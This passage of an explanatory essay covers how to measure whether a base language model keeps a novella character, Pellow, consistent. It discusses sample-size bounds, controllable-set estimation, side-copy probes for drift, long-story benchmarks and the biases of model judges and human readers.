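If a test covers 30 novellas of 200 passages each, and passages within a novella have a correlation of only 0.05, the 6,000 passages provide about as much information as 548 independent ones. Finding no breaks then shows only that the break rate is below 0.55%. Without any breaks, the writer also can't estimate the correlation from the test.

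The simplest solution is to count novellas instead of passages. If 90% of novellas were free of breaks, 29 out of 29 would be free of them less than 5% of the time. So if 29 novellas, each from its own opening, have no breaks, we can be 95% confident that more than 90% of such novellas would have none. This takes 5,800 passages and requires no assumption about how passages within a novella depend on one another.

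When the test finds breaks, she can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole openings. She draws 40 openings at random from her 40, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference between the settings, and does this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true difference. For the same reason, she learns more from 40 openings with one continuation each than from two openings with 20 each.

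### Reachable and controllable sets

A break-free curve shows how long a property lasts under one setting. GenCtrl (Cheng et al., January 2026) instead estimates which outcomes a user can get by varying the input, and from how many starting texts the user can get them.

The method divides the possible outcomes into $N$ bins and ignores any with a probability below $p$. To find every remaining bin from one starting text with confidence $1-\delta$, the user needs this many independent samples:

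$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

The reasoning resembles the $3/n$ rule. All $m$ samples miss a bin of probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^m$, and the formula accounts for $N$ such bins. With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, it gives $m = 104$ samples. In a check on one model, about 40 were enough, so the formula is conservative.

To estimate the controllable set, the user repeats this from $k$ random starting texts and keeps the outcomes that turned up from all of them. The guarantee is for outcomes that the user can reach from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting texts:

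$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the limit on how much of the estimated set is included by mistake, and $\delta_C$ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. With the settings Cheng and colleagues used for text formality, the two formulas require about 60 starting texts and just over 200 samples from each, or roughly 12,400 dialogues.

In that experiment, the user asked for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. A classifier scored the reply, and for up to five turns the user told the model its score and the target. Without examples, none of the three models could reach every level of formality. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B could do so by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 3B could not. The models often overshot. When asked for 96.31% formality, Qwen3 kept writing sentences that scored above 99%, such as "Kindly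 proceed to the designated location at once."

Larger Qwen3 models reached more levels, but without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, while choosing levels at random would miss by 0.33.

All three models in the main experiment were instruction-tuned, and the published stories are mostly single sentences. The guarantees also apply only to the chosen inputs, starting texts and scorer, so the results provide little evidence about a base model writing a novella.

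The method itself would work with a base model. The inputs would be lines the writer might add to the text, and the starting texts would be pages from the novella, including some where Pellow has just screamed. With only two outcomes, calm and not calm, the formula requires 72 samples per page. If Pellow is calm in none of them, the writer can be 95% confident that those lines calm her less than 5% of the time. A few calm samples would show only that calm is possible from that page. The writer would still need the break-free curve to find out how long the calm lasts.

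### Testing a character on a side copy

Pellow's temper may have changed long before a scene provokes her. The writer can check it at any point by copying the context and adding a provocation to the copy. Deleting the copy afterwards keeps the test out of the story.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, used this method on simulated conversations between two instruction-tuned models, one of which played a client with an assigned personality. Before the conversation, they asked the client what principles guided its decisions, how it coped with stress and what motivated it. At set points they repeated the questions in a separate call that included the conversation so far. They turned each answer into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and measured drift as

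$$\text{drift}_t = 1-\cos\left(E(A_0),E(A_t)\right)$$

where $A_0$ is the first answer and $A_t$ the later one. The score is 0 when the vectors point the same way. The area under its curve summarizes drift over the whole conversation, but the score doesn't show what changed. A new mood and a new topic could move an answer equally far.

A base model needs a different kind of probe. If "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" appears in the middle of a detective story, the model may continue with a magazine interview. The probe should be a piece of the story that leaves Pellow's reaction open:

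> At nine the next morning a man she had never met walked into the station and called her a liar. Pellow

The writer samples 50 short continuations and counts how many keep Pellow calm. She uses the same sentences at every checkpoint and takes the first reading just after the opening, because the text hasn't established Pellow before then. Luo and Laban used a temperature of 0, which gives one answer, but the writer should use her normal settings because she wants to know how often Pellow would lose her temper. An insult may itself invite an outburst, so the change in the count since the first reading matters more than the count itself.

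### What long-narrative benchmarks measure

Published benchmarks test stories at least as long as the novella, but mostly on models trained to follow instructions. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, which has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A model judge looks for contradictions and has to quote both conflicting passages. The prompts are instructions, and the published results include no model identified as a plain base model.

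Errors in facts and timelines were the most common. The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length, and contradictions tended to appear 40 to 60% of the way through a story. In two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, entropy was 12 to 19% higher in the erroneous passages than in the text as a whole. High entropy may help find passages to check, although a base model's entropy also rises at harmless choices, such as a surname.

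The judge can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, so in a detective story it could well count a clerk's lie about the tide tables as an error.

Judges also miss more errors as stories get longer. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) found that the reported error rate of an early version of their system fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words and again between 50,000 and 100,000, although the writing hadn't improved. They therefore had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words. A writer can do the same at each checkpoint with a fixed window of, say, 20 passages.

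This method was used to compare two ways of carrying a story forward, with each pair of stories starting from the same outline. When DeepSeek V4 Flash worked from a summary rewritten after every chapter, it made 9.2 errors per 10,000 words in short stories and 11.8 at 100,000 words. When it used a system that kept separate entries for characters, past events and unresolved promises, and could search earlier chapters, the rates were 6.4 and 7.2. This supports keeping facts as separate entries, at least for instruction-tuned models.

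Error rates from different judges aren't comparable. Li and colleagues found about 1 error per 10,000 words in text from DOME, a story-writing system, while Wan and Chen, counting the same way, found between 7 and 10. The underlying models and prompts also differed, so the difference in judges may not explain the whole gap.

*NarrativeWorldBench* (Mann, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 systems on audio dramas. Each system read the first episodes of a series and a plan for an episode 10 to 200 episodes later, then wrote that later episode. GPT-5's score for matching the expected plot beats fell from 0.93 at the shortest gap to 0.73 at the longest. The systems never wrote the episodes in between, so the decline reflects the missing story rather than errors that a model accumulated while writing.

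The list includes Llama 3.1 405B, but it's unclear from the list whether this was the base or the instruction-tuned version. Most of the researchers work for Pocket FM, an audio drama company, and the company's model did best at the longer gaps. The researchers also had 12 professional writers rate how controllable the systems were, which is rare for a benchmark. The writers rated Pocket FM's model 1.3 points above Claude Opus 4.5 on a seven-point scale, but each trial covered only five episodes.

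### Model judges and human readers

A writer with thousands of passages to score will probably want an instruction-tuned model to do most of the reading. A person still has to read every passage the model flags, because when breaks are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real breaks. If the model wrongly flags 1% of good passages and the true break rate is 0.05%, a test of 6,000 passages produces about 60 false alarms and three real breaks.

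Luo and Laban's results show the same problem. They used a model judge to find conversations in which one speaker took on the other's role. In a sample where this was common, 97% of the judge's flags were correct. After they changed how the software labeled the speakers, human checkers found no such conversations, but the judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations, depending on the pair of models.

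Judges also miss errors. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories, their judge found 55% of them. At that detection rate, the upper limit on the rate of breaks after 6,000 passages without a flag rises from 0.05% to 0.09%. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found only 17% of the contradictions, so human reading isn't a good substitute for this task. The writer should use a judge to find contradictions and check its quotations herself.

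Judgments of quality are less reliable, especially for comparing base and instruction-tuned models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a model judge rate stories written by humans and by language models. The human raters found the two sets mostly similar in quality. The model judge rated the machine-written stories much higher, without being told who had written each story. It also gave every machine-written story a perfect score for originality, so those scores can't help a writer choose between two settings.

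*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a similar bias in literature reviews. Experts ranked human drafts first, but the uncalibrated judge rated them 310 on overall usefulness, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2. The paper suggests that the judge mistakes model-like fluency for quality. If this applies to fiction, a judge would tend to prefer an instruction-tuned model's tidy chapter to a base model's rougher one, even if the base model's sounds more like Pellow.

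Some evidence favours judges. *LitBench* (2025) found that the strongest general-purpose models predicted which stories readers prefer almost as well as models trained for that task. However, its labels come from readers' upvotes, and readers may like a passage that is wrong for the book.

Labels also affect judges. *The Silent Judge* (Mariorivad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) attached invented labels to pairs of texts, including creative writing. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured texts labelled as new over those labelled as old, and texts by an "expert" over those by a "human" or a language model. The Pellow title page, dated 1958, could therefore lower the novella's scores, so the writer should remove it before judging. People have similar biases. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a paper on such biases in judgments of literary style, cites evidence that people find machine-written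 arguments less convincing once they know the source.

The writer therefore needs a blind human reader when she compares a base model with an instruction-tuned one, or when the property she is measuring is a matter of voice. She shuffles the passages so that the reader can't tell which model or setting produced them, or how far into the story they come. Each passage should come with the page before it, because a reader who doesn't know Pellow can't judge whether a scream is out of character for him. She should also include a few passages that she has deliberately spoiled, to see how many the reader misses.
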